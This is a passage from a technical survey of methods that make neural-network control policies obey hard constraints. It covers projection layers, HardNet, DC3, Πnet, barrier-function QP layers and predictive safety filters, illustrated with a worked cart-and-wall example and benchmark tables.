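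For control, Markgraf and colleagues compared differentiating the projection as part of the policy with treating it as part of the environment, so that the learning algorithm receives only the outcome of each proposed action. Both versions project every action during training and have the same best achievable reward. For some algorithms, even the updates are identical. One is A2C, which picks actions at random around a learned average and estimates only the value of each state.

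The two versions differ for TD3, an algorithm with a deterministic policy that learns from a critic's gradient. Markgraf and colleagues tested it on a pendulum, a planar quadrotor, a building's energy system and a navigation task with obstacles. Without a remedy for lost gradients, differentiating the projection worked slightly better on the pendulum and clearly worse on the other three, where several training runs failed to converge.

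Treating the projection as part of the environment doesn't remove action aliasing. A perfect critic would give (2, 1) and (3, 2) the same value, so its gradient along the line between them would also be zero. Markgraf and colleagues suggest that a learned critic's errors help by leaving some gradient for the policy to follow, whereas the exact derivative of the projection is always zero in that direction.

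The ranking changed when they added remedies to both versions. They subtracted a penalty proportional to the squared correction from the reward in the version with the projection in the environment, and used either the distance term or the extra critic in the differentiated version. On every task, at least one of these two matched or beat the penalised environment version. Of the two, the extra critic did better on the pendulum, the quadrotor and the energy system, where good actions tend to be safe. The distance term did better in the navigation task, where the shortest route passes close to the obstacles and the best allowed action is usually on the boundary. These comparisons use the best of four penalty weights for each method, and on the pendulum a large weight could seriously harm the environment version.

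The differentiated version took 3 to 12 times as long to train. When the environment projects the actions, it solves one optimisation problem for each action the machine takes. The differentiated version also solves and differentiates a problem for every stored state in every batch. The difference in training time was smallest in the navigation task, which had the simplest constraints, and largest for the quadrotor and the energy system, which have more state variables and actions than the pendulum.

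## Cheaper and more general constraint layers

An exact projection requires solving an optimisation problem at every control step, and training through it requires solving many more. The set of allowed actions must also be *convex*, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. "Steer at least 0.3 to the left or at least 0.3 to the right" is not convex, because driving straight on lies between the two but is not allowed. Later designs need less computation or cover more kinds of constraint, but in exchange each one accepts fewer limits, meets them less exactly, runs more slowly or covers fewer inputs.

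### A formula for a few linear limits

Projecting onto a single linear limit aᵀu ≤ b needs no solver. If û is the network's proposal, the projection is

u = û − a·max(0, aᵀû − b)/‖a‖².

With several limits, there is generally no such formula for the nearest allowed action. HardNet, the method of Min and Azizan, computes an allowed action that need not be the nearest. It writes the limits in state x as bˡ(x) ≤ A(x)u ≤ bᵘ(x) and outputs

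u = û + A⁺[max(0, bˡ − Aû) − max(0, Aû − bᵘ)],

where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹. The square brackets contain the amount by which each row of Aû misses its range. Since AA⁺ is the identity matrix, the correction moves every violated row exactly onto its limit and leaves the values of the other rows unchanged. The guarantee is exact, apart from rounding.

In the two-motor example, the total power can be at most 1.2, and the second motor must get between 0.5 and 1. If the network outputs (1, 0.8), the total is 0.6 too high, but the second motor is within its range. HardNet doesn't change the second motor's power and subtracts the whole 0.6 from the first, which gives (0.4, 0.8). Projection would give (0.7, 0.5).

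The formula works only if the rows of A are linearly independent in every state ("full row rank"), so A can't have more rows than there are actions. The motor example breaks this limit because it has only two actions, and the first motor's range from 0 to 1 adds a third row. If the designer leaves that row out, the formula changes the proposal (0.1, 0.2) to (−0.2, 0.5), which gives the first motor negative power.

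Rows that are almost linearly dependent also cause trouble. With the rows (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), correcting a violation of 0.3 in the first row lowers the first action by 0.3, so the second action must rise by 3 to keep the second row's value unchanged.

A constraint layer could make a network less expressive. For example, a layer that always outputs the same safe action would satisfy the constraints but be useless. Min and Azizan prove that HardNet avoids this problem. Suppose the inputs come from a closed, bounded set, A(x) is continuous and has full row rank, and the networks without the layer can approximate every function in some class. Then the networks with the layer can approximate every function in that class that satisfies the constraints. The proof works because a network close to such a function can violate the constraints only slightly, so the layer's correction is small. They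 prove a similar theorem for exact projection onto convex sets. Neither theorem shows that training will find the right weights.

RAYEN, another fast method, pulls the output along a straight line towards a fixed point inside the allowed set. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) points out that RAYEN needs a lot of computation beforehand and doesn't directly apply when the allowed set changes with the input, as it does with the battery's limits.

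### Completion and correction

*DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) presents an earlier method for problems with both equations and inequalities. The network outputs only some of the variables, and a *completion* step solves the equations for the rest, using either a formula or an iterative solver. A *correction* step then uses gradient descent to reduce any violation of the inequalities, recomputing the completed variables so that the equations still hold.

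Suppose the two motors must deliver exactly 1.2 in total and the second needs at least 0.5. If the network outputs u₁ = 1, completion sets u₂ = 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, which is 0.3 too low. The squared violation is (u₁ − 0.7)², and each gradient step of size 0.1 removes a fifth of the remaining violation. After ten steps, the policy outputs about (0.73, 0.47). The total is still 1.2, but the second motor remains slightly below its minimum of 0.5.

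More steps would bring the action as close to the limit as desired, so the guarantee is *asymptotic*, meaning that it holds as the number of steps approaches infinity. Donti and colleagues state that convergence is certain only for linear constraints. For nonlinear ones, they rely on the network to propose solutions that nearly satisfy the constraints, so they also penalise violations during training. Without these penalties, the largest inequality violation on a test with linear constraints averaged 23.8, compared with 0.00 for the full method.

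One test of DC3 was scheduling the generators in a 57-node power grid while satisfying the nonlinear equations of the grid's physics. DC3's average cost was 3.82, close to the solver's 3.81, and its violations rounded to zero. A plain network with penalties broke the equations by up to 0.19. DC3 handled all 100 test cases together in 0.089 seconds on a graphics processor, or 0.906 seconds on an ordinary processor. The solver took 0.949 seconds per case on an ordinary processor.

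A controller needs one answer at a time, so figures for whole batches are a poor guide to its performance. On a convex QP with 100 variables, the ordinary solver OSQP took about 2 milliseconds per problem and found better solutions than DC3. An exact solver may therefore be fast enough for many controllers.

Min and Azizan compared HardNet with DC3 on three tasks, using the same hardware for all methods. On the function-fitting task from the section on penalties, DC3's largest violation averaged 2.31, while HardNet had none. The second task was a non-convex optimisation problem of the kind Donti and colleagues introduced, with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. These constraints make 100 rows, the most that HardNet can handle with 100 outputs. The third was the unicycle task with barrier conditions, also from the section on penalties. The table gives the results for the last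 two tasks. Times are for the whole test set, and lower is better in every column unless a method breaks the constraints.

| Method | Optimisation: objective | Largest violation | Time | Unicycle: cost | Largest violation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary solver | −14.28 | 0 | 1,182 ms | 948 | 0 | 579 ms |
| Plain network | −27.43 | 15.1 | 0.3 ms | 422 | 158 | 0.2 ms |
| Network with penalty | −13.13 | 0.4 | 0.4 ms | 480 | 6.9 | 0.2 ms |
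| DC3 | −12.57 | 0.0 | 9.6 ms | 480 | 6.9 | 15.7 ms |
| HardNet | −14.10 | 0.0 | 6.7 ms | 519 | 0 | 2.7 ms |

In the optimisation task, HardNet came within about 1% of the solver's objective. In the unicycle task, DC3 did no better than a penalty, although the constraints there were linear in the action, the case where more correction steps would eventually satisfy them.

The ordinary solver had a high trajectory cost in the unicycle task mainly because it projected the commands of a simple controller that ignores the obstacles, so nothing optimised the trajectory as a whole. HardNet's policy added a trained network to the same controller and satisfied the same conditions at 45% lower cost. This is further evidence that training with the constraint layer in place improves the policy. Training HardNet's policy took 370 minutes, compared with 256 for the plain network.

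### Splitting a projection into easy ones

Πnet, the method of Grontas and colleagues, has no rank condition and covers most common convex constraints, including linear limits and limits on the length of a vector. Its output converges to the true projection as the number of iterations grows.

Πnet describes the allowed set as the overlap of two sets that are each easy to project onto. For the motors, it adds a third variable for the total power. One set contains all triples in which this variable equals u₁ + u₂, and projecting onto it takes one matrix multiplication. The other is a box that limits each motor and the total separately, and projecting onto it means clipping each number.

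An algorithm called Douglas–Rachford splitting combines the two. It keeps a working point s and repeats three steps:

1. Project s onto the set defined by the equations. Call the result z.
2. Reflect s through z, move the result some way towards the network's proposal, and clip it to the box. Call this t.
3. Move s by a multiple of t − z.

If some allowed point satisfies the limits with slack, z and t converge to the same point, the projection. In practice the layer stops after a fixed number of rounds and outputs z, which satisfies every equation up to rounding but may slightly violate the inequalities. Training differentiates the final point implicitly, as for a QP layer, instead of backpropagating through all the rounds.

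Grontas and colleagues also used the test problems from *DC3*, both at their original size and in a larger version with 1,000 variables and 1,000 constraints. They ran all the methods on one machine. They counted a problem as solved if the answer violated no constraint by more than 0.001 and its objective was within 5% of the ordinary solver's. On the non-convex problems, Πnet's answers were well within both thresholds. DC3 diverged on the large ones until they reduced the step size of its correction to 10⁻⁸, and even then its constraint violations and objective values were too poor for its answers to be useful. A general-purpose differentiable QP solver did better than DC3 but needed about 14 hours of training on the large problems. At run time, every learned method was much faster than the ordinary solver, and DC3 was slightly faster than Πnet. Min and Azizan used different hardware, so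 their times aren't comparable with these.

In a planning task, Πnet output whole trajectories for a fleet of vehicles. The equality constraints were the vehicles' dynamics, so every plan followed the model exactly. The inequality constraints limited position, speed, acceleration and jerk. The longest plans had 750 steps and about 9,000 variables and constraints. But nothing prevented collisions between vehicles, because collision avoidance is not a convex constraint.

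### Nonlinear constraints by repeated linearisation

Andrea Goertzen and Kaveh Alim, with Min and Azizan, extended HardNet to nonlinear constraints in *HardNet++* (April 2026). A smooth constraint is almost linear near any point, so the layer can apply HardNet's formula to the linear approximation, move to the resulting point and repeat. For the constraint u² ≤ 1 and the proposal u = 2, u² exceeds the limit by 3 and has slope 4, so the next point is 2 − 3/4 = 1.25. The following points are 1.025 and 1.0003, so the violation shrinks quickly, but it never quite reaches zero.

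With several constraints this can fail. HardNet's formula keeps every satisfied constraint at its current value, and sometimes the point can't reach the allowed set without changing that value. HardNet++ therefore uses the damped step

−Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹r,

where J contains the slopes of the constraints, r contains the violations and ε is a positive number. Damping lets satisfied constraints change a little. It also makes the matrix invertible for any number of constraints, so the rank condition disappears.

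The convergence theorem assumes that ε is large enough, the constraints are smooth, and the squared violation has a steep enough slope wherever it is above zero. The last condition fails at the centre of a round obstacle, where the violation is largest but its slope is zero in every direction. The step is therefore zero, and the point stays in the obstacle.

Goertzen and colleagues tested the method on plans for a unicycle that had to drive round an elliptical obstacle. Each plan had 10 steps, with 50 variables and 80 constraints, and the layer made 500 iterations. They compared the plans for 100 starting positions with those of an ordinary solver, IPOPT:

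| Method | Average excess cost | Largest excess cost | Largest error in the dynamics | Largest obstacle violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet++ | 1.4% | 18% | 0.058 | 0.006 |
| DC3 | 14% | 122% | 0 | 0.066 |
| Network with penalty | 25% | 123% | 0.209 | 0.045 |

HardNet++ produced the best plans by a wide margin. Its worst obstacle violation put the vehicle inside the ellipse by about 0.3% of the ellipse's size, which a small safety margin would cover. Its error in the dynamics is harder to deal with, because some planned positions differ slightly from those the model predicts for the planned actions. DC3 avoids this error by using the dynamics equations to compute the rest of the plan, but its worst obstacle violation was larger than that of the penalty method.

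### Allowed sets in several pieces

HardNet++ can handle non-convex constraints, but only approximately. Two other methods from 2026 give exact guarantees for sets made of several *polyhedra* (convex shapes with flat sides), but both still need a solver.

*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) chooses one piece and projects onto it. A second network, the classifier, estimates the distance from the proposal to each piece. The layer rules out pieces that are empty in the current state, picks the remaining piece with the smallest estimate and solves an ordinary QP for it. In the steering example, a proposal of 0.1 to the right becomes 0.3 to the right. If the classifier makes a mistake, the car steers 0.3 to the left instead, which is a larger change but still allowed. The guarantee therefore holds even when the classifier is wrong, as long as at least one piece is non-empty.

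ShardNet can limit the next state instead of the action. If the plant is piecewise linear and the allowed next states form a union of polyhedra, then the actions that lead to them from a given state also form a union of polyhedra.

Chung and Kousik tested this on a double integrator, the system behind the cart example, with an allowed region made of two polyhedra. The policy had to imitate a simple linear controller while keeping the system inside the region. Some error was unavoidable, because a perfect copy of the controller would be unsafe. An ordinary network had an error of only 0.000008, but it let the system leave the region from many states. An earlier method that repairs such a network until it is safe raised the error to 0.8. ShardNet's error was 0.3, and its policy was safe even before training.

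In a harder test, a small ReLU network defined the safe region. Converting it into polyhedra produced 5,325 to 13,251 pieces. When a verifier had confirmed that the region was sound, none of the simulated runs from 3,000 starting points broke a constraint within ten steps. With an unverified region, 0.67% of runs broke one, and in 0.17% the layer found no allowed action. All these systems have two state variables. Chung and Kousik say the solver is the bottleneck at run time.

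*DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) handles either-or rules with a single linear program and no classifier. Suppose the output y must lie in [0, 3] or [7, 10], and the network proposes 4.5. The smallest convex set that contains both intervals is [0, 10], which also contains 4.5, so projecting onto it would leave the output at 4.5.

Pal and Li add a second variable η, which must be at least the distance from y to the proposal, 4.5, and then form the smallest convex set around both pieces. The smallest η over the left interval is 1.5, at y = 3, and the smallest over the right interval is 2.5, at y = 7. A straight edge of the convex set joins these two points. Minimising η selects the lower end of this edge, so the output is 3, the nearest allowed value.

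If the network proposes 5, both ends of the edge have η = 2, so every point on the edge is optimal, including the forbidden y = 5. The guarantee therefore requires a solver that always returns a corner of the set, as the simplex algorithm does.

The number of pieces multiplies when several rules apply at once. Ten rules with two options each have up to 1,024 combinations, and the exact version has to list them all. Treating each rule separately takes less computation, but the resulting corners may break the rules.

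In a simulated cooling system with three actions and seven rules, the exact version satisfied the rules in every test case. It took 28.6 milliseconds per decision and the faster version took 25.0, while a plain network took less than a thousandth of a millisecond. Both versions are fast enough for a cooling system but far too slow for the impact wrench, which needs a command every millisecond. They also had much smaller prediction errors than the plain network, especially under conditions that differed from the training data.

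On a second task, classifying cells from their gene activity, the rules helped only when training data were scarce. With enough data, the plain network was more accurate than the networks that obeyed the rules. Some of these rules also contradicted each other, and in those cases the layer passed the network's output through unchanged, without any guarantee.

### Constraints in the weights

All the methods so far correct the network's output. POLICE, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2023, instead changes the network's parameters so that the outputs for a chosen region of inputs need no correction.

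A ReLU network is linear wherever its on/off pattern stays the same. If the pattern is the same throughout a polyhedron, a linear limit that holds at all the corners also holds everywhere inside. The cart's two-neuron network already has a single pattern where p is at least 6 and v is at least zero. Both neurons are off there, so u is always −1.

During training, POLICE creates such a region by adjusting each neuron's bias (the constant it adds to its weighted sum) so that every corner of the region stays on the same side of the neuron's switching point. Bouvier and colleagues built their reinforcement learning method on POLICE.

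One region is often not enough, so *mPOLICE* (Ataei, Cheong and Butscher, 2025) extends the method to several. If two regions share an on/off pattern, the network is also linear everywhere between them, which may ruin its performance there. mPOLICE therefore gives each region a different pattern. Changing the biases alone can't always achieve this. For example, a neuron that computes wx + b with a positive w can't be on for x between 0 and 1 and off for x between 2 and 3, because its value rises with x. So mPOLICE also adjusts the weights, solving small optimisation problems during training.

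The network is then exactly linear in each region, but the limit is enforced by a penalty at the corners, which training reduces to a chosen tolerance. Ataei and colleagues trained a network to approximate a sine curve while obeying a different constraint on each of two intervals. The violation fell from 0.026 to 0.0008, and the mean squared error outside the intervals rose by 64%. Enforcing the constraints increased training time from 47 to 61 seconds and added no time when the network ran.

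A penalty at the corners of such a region is much safer than an ordinary penalty, because checking the corners gives the exact worst violation in the whole region. But a box over n inputs has 2ⁿ corners. Checking them all is manageable for 12 state variables, which give 4,096 corners, but infeasible for a policy that reads camera images.

Magnouche, Driouch and colleagues (2026), in *CG4AI*, also avoid using a solver at run time. They train several models and use a linear program to choose a weighted average of them that satisfies linear constraints at a list of inputs. A search can find the inputs where the average violates the constraints most and add them to the list. The guarantee covers only the inputs on the list, and the policy has to run every model with a non-zero weight.

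The table includes the exact QP layer for comparison. "Exact" ignores rounding and solver tolerances, and every guarantee assumes that an allowed output exists.

| Method | Constraints | Guarantee | Work at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| QP projection | Linear | Exact | One QP |
| HardNet | Linear, with no more rows than outputs | Exact | One matrix formula |
| DC3 | Equations and inequalities | Asymptotic if linear, otherwise empirical | Completion and 5–10 gradient steps |
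| Πnet | Convex | Exact for equations, asymptotic for inequalities | A fixed number of simple projections |
| HardNet++ | Smooth, including non-convex | Asymptotic, under conditions on the slopes | Up to hundreds of linear systems |
| ShardNet | Unions of polyhedra | Exact | A classifier and one QP |
| DisjunctiveNet, all combinations | Either-or rules with linear limits | Exact if the solver returns a corner | One linear program, possibly very large |
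| DisjunctiveNet, separate rules | Either-or rules with linear limits | Empirical | One smaller linear program |
| mPOLICE | Linear, in chosen input regions | Exactly linear network, limit met to a tolerance | None |
| CG4AI | Linear, at listed inputs | Exact at those inputs if the linear program finds suitable weights | Several models |

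## From a permitted action to a safe trajectory

Each layer so far guarantees something about a single action. For the cart, such a layer can't enforce the obvious constraint, that the next position must not exceed 10, because the next position is p' = p + v, which doesn't depend on the action u.

Suppose the cart is at position 5 with speed 2, and the network proposes u = 0.8. The next position is 7, so the layer returns 0.8 unchanged, and the speed rises to 2.8. Even if the policy brakes as hard as it can from then on, the cart moves to 9.8 and then to 11.6, past the wall. The layer doesn't change the action at position 7 because every action there leads to 9.8, which is allowed. At 9.8 every action leads to 11.6, so the layer's optimisation problem has no solution.

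Checking one step further ahead doesn't help here. The position after two steps is p + 2v + u, which does depend on u. From position 5 with speed 2, it is 9 + u, which is at most 10, so the layer still accepts 0.8. One step later, the same formula gives 12.6 + u, which exceeds 10 for every action between −1 and 1. *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) argues that a controller that plans several steps ahead is more likely to keep finding allowed actions than one that projects each action separately. It does not establish the conditions under which the controller always finds one.

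Control engineers measure this kind of delay by the *relative degree* of a constraint, the number of times one has to differentiate the constrained quantity before the action appears. A limit on the cart's speed has relative degree 1, because a push changes the speed directly. The wall limits the cart's position, so it has relative degree 2. Constraints are much easier to enforce one step at a time when the constrained quantity responds immediately to the action. *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (Bagci, Bi and colleagues, 2026) limits a robot's contact force and speed at each step of a manipulation task. Its layer uses a formula to compute the allowed actions from the current state of the robot's low-level controller, then projects the proposed action onto them without a solver.

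### The cart's safe set

If the cart brakes as hard as it can, its speed falls by 1 at every step, and after n steps its position is

p + nv − n(n − 1)/2.

No other sequence of actions gives a smaller position at any step. The cart can therefore avoid the wall exactly when

p + nv − n(n − 1)/2 ≤ 10 for n = 0, 1, 2, and so on.

If the speed is at most 10, the conditions up to n = 10 imply all the later ones.

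The states that meet these conditions form a *control-invariant set*: from each one, some allowed action keeps the next state inside the set. For the cart, full braking does this, because braking for n steps from the next state is the same as braking for n + 1 steps from the current one. The set is as large as possible, since a crash is unavoidable from every state outside it. The earlier envelope, W ≤ 10, is slightly smaller because W is the largest value of the same formula over all real n, not just whole numbers. For a cart moving forwards, this adds at most 1/8 to the position.

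A layer can now require the next state to lie in the set:

p + v + n(v + u) − n(n − 1)/2 ≤ 10 for every n.

Each condition is linear in u, so it fits into a quadratic program. From position 5 with speed 2, n = 1 gives u ≤ 1, n = 2 and n = 3 both give u ≤ 0, and larger values of n give looser limits. The layer therefore reduces u from 0.8 to 0. The cart moves to position 7, still at speed 2, and from there the layer permits only full braking. The cart passes 9 and stops at 10.

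The layer's optimisation problem has a solution in every state of the set, and every solution leads to another state in the set. Obeying the constraints now therefore always leaves a way to obey them at the next step, a property called *recursive feasibility*. It holds for any network, trained or untrained, because the argument doesn't depend on the network.

Most machines have no known formula as simple as the cart's. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways to represent a safe set: computing it explicitly, describing it with a barrier function, or defining it through the existence of a backup plan.

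### Barrier functions in a QP layer

The barrier certificates described earlier concern a finished policy. A *control barrier function* b instead concerns what the plant can do. It is at least zero on a chosen set of states, and in each of these states some allowed action must satisfy

rate of change of b ≥ −k·b

for a positive number k. So b may fall quickly while it is large, but it has to stop falling when it reaches zero. The collision limit in Pham and colleagues' robot arm had this form. If the plant is *control-affine*, meaning that its rate of change depends linearly on the action in any given state, the condition is linear in the action too and becomes one row of a QP.

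For the wall, b = 10 − p doesn't work, because its rate of change is −v. The usual remedy is to apply the condition twice. Treat the cart in continuous time, so that p changes at the rate v and v at the rate u. The first application gives a speed limit that tightens near the wall, v ≤ k₁(10 − p). Applying the condition to this speed limit gives

u ≤ k₁k₂(10 − p) − (k₁ + k₂)v.

The speed limit depends on k₁. With k₁ = 1, the limit at position 5 is 5. A cart at that speed would have to brake with u = −5, but its limit is −1, so the QP has no solution and the cart crashes. With k₁ = 0.25, the required braking never exceeds 1 between position −6 and the wall. But this lowers the speed limit at position 5 to 1.25, even though the cart could stop in time from a speed of 3.16.

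In *BarrierNet*, Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021) let the network choose numbers like k₁ and k₂ in each situation, along with the proposed action. Training differentiates through the QP, so the network can learn to be less cautious where caution reduces performance. The designer must supply a control-affine model of the plant, a differentiable function for each constraint and a controller for the network to imitate.

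In one test, a car merging into traffic had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. An optimal controller needed 30 seconds to compute its solution, while the trained policy took less than 0.01 seconds. The optimal controller drives exactly at the limit, and policies trained to imitate it sometimes fell slightly below 1.8 seconds because the layer recomputes the action only at intervals. Ten policies trained to imitate a more cautious controller all kept the distance. In a second test, the trained policy steered a wheeled robot round an obstacle. The robot also avoided the obstacle when the QP layer had fixed coefficients, but it took a wider detour, and it hit the obstacle when controlled by a plain network.

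Xiao and colleagues also prove that their layer keeps the plant safe, provided the coefficients vary smoothly enough. The proof assumes that the QP always has a solution. When the actions are limited, it may not have one, as the cart with k₁ = 1 shows, and a network that can set k₁ may output a value for which no solution exists.

Miao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Opt-ODENet*, used a similar layer to steer a simulated unicycle past an obstacle to a target. Turning doesn't move a unicycle sideways at once, so they applied the constraint to a point slightly ahead of it, which does move at once. The network had two layers and a hidden size of 64, and training also adjusted the coefficient k:

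| Policy | Mean error | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| No QP layer | 0.16 | yes |
| QP layer added after training | 0.71 | no |
| Trained with the layer, k fixed at 5 | 0.36 | no |
| Trained with the layer, k fixed at 10 | 0.25 | no |
| Trained with the layer, k learned (13.4) | 0.20 | no |

Adding the layer only after training gave more than three times the error of the best policy trained through it. The benefit of learning k is less clear. The learned value is larger than both fixed values, and the error falls as k rises, so a fixed k of 13 might have done equally well. The QP also places no limits on the unicycle's speed or turning rate, which avoids the conflict that arises with the cart.

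Miao and colleagues assume that the designer already has a barrier function, and call this reasonable because the plant's equations are known. But the designer still has to construct a valid function, which Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2022) describe in *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function* as challenging, especially for constraints with a high relative degree. Designers can usually find a cautious one by hand, but it covers only part of the true safe set.

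### Projecting onto stabilising actions

A layer can enforce convergence as well as avoidance, by allowing only actions that make a Lyapunov function V decrease.

Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies*, take V from *robust control*, a branch of engineering that designs controllers to withstand every disturbance within a given bound. They write the plant as

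rate of change of x = Ax + Bu + Gw, with ‖w‖ ≤ ‖Cx + Du‖.

The vector w represents outside disturbances and the difference between the real plant and the linear model. Given the matrices, a standard optimisation finds a linear controller u = Kx and a quadratic function V = xᵀPx such that V shrinks at a rate of at least αV under every permitted w. Engineers using robust control would normally stop there and use the linear controller.

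Donti and colleagues keep V but allow actions other than Kx. In each state, they compute the set of all actions that make V shrink at the required rate even under the worst permitted w, and project the network's output onto this set. The set is convex and always contains Kx, so it is never empty.

Suppose a plant's state x changes at the rate x + u + w, where u is the control action and w is a disturbance with |w| at most half of |x|, and that V = x² and α = 1. Without control, x grows. For positive x, the worst disturbance is w = 0.5x, and V then changes at the rate 2x(1.5x + u). This is at most −x², as required, exactly when u ≤ −2x. The linear controller u = −2x therefore gives the weakest permitted action, and the network can output a stronger one if that serves its objective better. If the motor could not push harder than 1, no permitted action would exist for x above 0.5. Donti and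 colleagues' sets of permitted actions include no such limit.

The method was tested on five simulated plants. The table gives the average loss over 50 runs, first under ordinary conditions and then under the most harmful disturbance that a second network could find within the bound. PPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and the last column shows the results for PPO with the projection added.

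| Plant | PPO | Robust linear controller | PPO with projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random plant, D = 0 | 21 / unstable | 253 / 1,009 | 33 / 2,321 |
| Random plant, D ≠ 0 | 82 / unstable | 199 / 1,900 | 80 / 1,669 |
| Cart with pole | 7.2 / 172 | 10.2 / 42 | 8.4 / 16 |
| Planar quadrotor | 7.7 / 138 | 13.8 / 65 | 8.3 / 27 |
| Small power grid | 0.61 / unstable | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 8.9 |

Under ordinary conditions, the projected network beat the robust linear controller on all five plants. Under the harmful disturbance, it always stayed stable, unlike the plain network, but on two plants its loss was much higher than the linear controller's. On one of these, the power grid, it was nine times as high. The projection guarantees how fast V shrinks, but the loss can still be large while V is shrinking.

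The amount of computation depends on D. If D is zero, as for the quadrotor, the set is defined by a single linear constraint and the projection can be computed with a formula. Fifty parallel runs took 1.3 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the plain network. For the cart-pole, the projection needs an iterative solver, which increased the time from 0.8 to 13 seconds. Training took 11.5 hours instead of 1.5. Robust model predictive control took 647 seconds for the same fifty runs.

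For the cart with a pole and the quadrotor, the bound on w holds only near the resting point, so Donti and colleagues started both inside a sublevel set of V that lies within the region where the bound applies. The state can't leave this set, so the bound remains valid. As with the cart's safe set, the guarantee depends on where the machine starts.

### Plans that end somewhere safe

Model predictive control can keep a plant safe without a description of the whole safe set. It needs only a small control-invariant set, the *terminal set*, and requires every plan to end there. For the cart, the terminal set can be all states at rest with p ≤ 10, where the action u = 0 keeps the cart in place. A layer can then solve

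minimise (u₀ − û)²

over plans u₀, u₁, …, u_{T−1} that obey the model, keep every position at or below 10 and every action between −1 and 1, and end in the terminal set. It outputs u₀.

When T = 3 and the cart is at position 5 with speed 2, the best plan for the proposal 0.8 is 0, −1, −1. The layer therefore outputs 0, as it did with the full safe set. With T = 2, the only possible plan from the same state is −1, −1, so the layer brakes harder than necessary. From position 0 with speed 4, no three-step plan brings the cart to rest, although four steps of full braking would stop it at 10. Longer plans cover more of the true safe set but take more computation.

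To show recursive feasibility, suppose a valid plan exists now and the cart carries out its first action. The remaining actions, followed by one that keeps the cart in the terminal set, form a valid plan for the next step. Such an action is guaranteed to exist only if the terminal set is control-invariant. Without a terminal set, a plan can end at high speed just before the wall, as one did in the two-step check.

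A *predictive safety filter* is a layer of this kind that can be added after any policy, including one trained without it. According to *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), if the solver can't find a new full-length plan, the filter plans over the steps remaining in its last successful plan. Once those steps run out, it switches to a controller designed for the terminal set. Schoellig and colleagues also describe a simpler filter that simulates the proposed action followed by a fixed backup policy, without optimising. If the simulated trajectory is unsafe, the backup policy acts instead. With full braking as the backup, the proposed action of 0.8 fails because the simulated cart reaches 11.6, so the cart brakes with −1. This is safe, but it is a larger correction than the 0 an optimiser would find.

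In *differentiable MPC*, the network shapes the plan instead of proposing an action. Bian, Feng and Shi (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization-based Control Policy with Convergence Analysis*, use the real system's costs to train the cost function and plant model inside the planning problem. The constraints on states and actions are fixed in advance. Such a policy can be easier to inspect than a plain network, because an engineer can see the plan behind each action. But the planning problem has a terminal cost and no terminal set, so recursive feasibility is not guaranteed. The plan is also only checked against the constraints using the learned model, which may not match the plant. Bian and colleagues prove that training converges to a stationary point, but only for problems without state or action constraints.

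All these methods solve an optimisation problem or run a simulation at every step. In *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*, Wu and Drgoňa (2026) try to avoid this with a plain network that needs no filter. To train it, they simulate the closed loop, differentiate through the model and penalise any state whose successor breaks a barrier condition. They derive a deterministic guarantee from a finite number of training samples, and in their simulations violations fell to zero as the number of samples grew.

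However, the result depends heavily on the assumption that, from every starting state where the constraint function h is at least zero, some sequence of actions satisfies the barrier condition. The cart with h = 10 − p does not meet this assumption. At position 9.8 with speed 1.8, h is positive, but every action takes the cart past the wall. So the designer has to start from a function that already describes a control-invariant set.

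### A buffer that pushes the state back

The methods above need a model, or at least bounds on its errors. POLICEd RL, the method of Bouvier and colleagues, works with a simulator whose equations are hidden. The constraint must be a single linear limit on the state. The designer marks out a buffer just inside this limit, and POLICE forces the network to be linear there. The policy is safe if it pushes the state away from the limit everywhere in the buffer, because a trajectory can't reach the limit without crossing the buffer.

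Because of linearity, this only needs to be checked at the buffer's corners. At each corner, the constrained quantity must fall at a rate of at least 2ε, where ε bounds how far the plant departs from a linear model inside the buffer. In discrete time, the buffer must also be wide enough that the state can't cross it in one step.

Bouvier and colleagues tested their method, which builds on TD3, on a simulated seven-joint arm that had to reach a target without entering a forbidden region. They ran each trained policy 500 times. PPO-Barrier learns a safety certificate together with the policy.

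| Method | Reached the target | No violation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, trained without a penalty | 99.8% | 53.4% | −45.7 |
| TD3, trained with a penalty | 75.8% | 28.4% | −45.2 |
| CPO | 2.0% | 89.9% | −96.7 |
| PPO-Barrier | 100% | 86.2% | −41.3 |
| POLICEd RL, trained without a penalty | 48.0% | 41.6% | −70.1 |
| POLICEd RL | 93.4% | 100% | −16.2 |

A linear buffer alone does not enforce the constraint, and the arm broke it in most runs when the POLICEd policy was trained without a penalty. Training has to make the policy satisfy the condition at the corners, and it may fail. The architecture makes a successful result easy to check. In a test with a pendulum on a cart, the POLICEd policy met the condition throughout the buffer after 1,180 training episodes, while an ordinary network with the same penalties never did.

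POLICEd RL can't protect the cart from its wall. Any buffer just before the wall has corners where the speed is positive, so the position rises there whatever the policy does. The method needs a constraint of relative degree 1, such as the arm's, where the actions change the joint angles directly. In *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems*, Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) extend the method to constraints like the wall by using the linear region to slow the machine before it reaches the limit. They prove that this works for plants without random disturbances, and test it in simulations of a pendulum and a space shuttle landing.

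Reinforcement learning can also handle delayed effects without a safe set by constraining whole trajectories, which include the consequences of earlier actions. Mestres and colleagues extended an existing algorithm to handle such constraints. They trained policies in simulation, then ran them on real humanoid and aerial robots without further training. This is a harder test than the simulations above, but the constraints hold only with high probability.

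### When no action is allowed

At position 7 with speed 2.8, the cart is outside its safe set, and the layer's problem has no solution. The cart could have started there, someone else could have driven it there, or a disturbance could have pushed it there. With a less exact safe set, the layer could also run out of actions because the set was not control-invariant. In either case, the solver reports an error, but the motor still needs a command.

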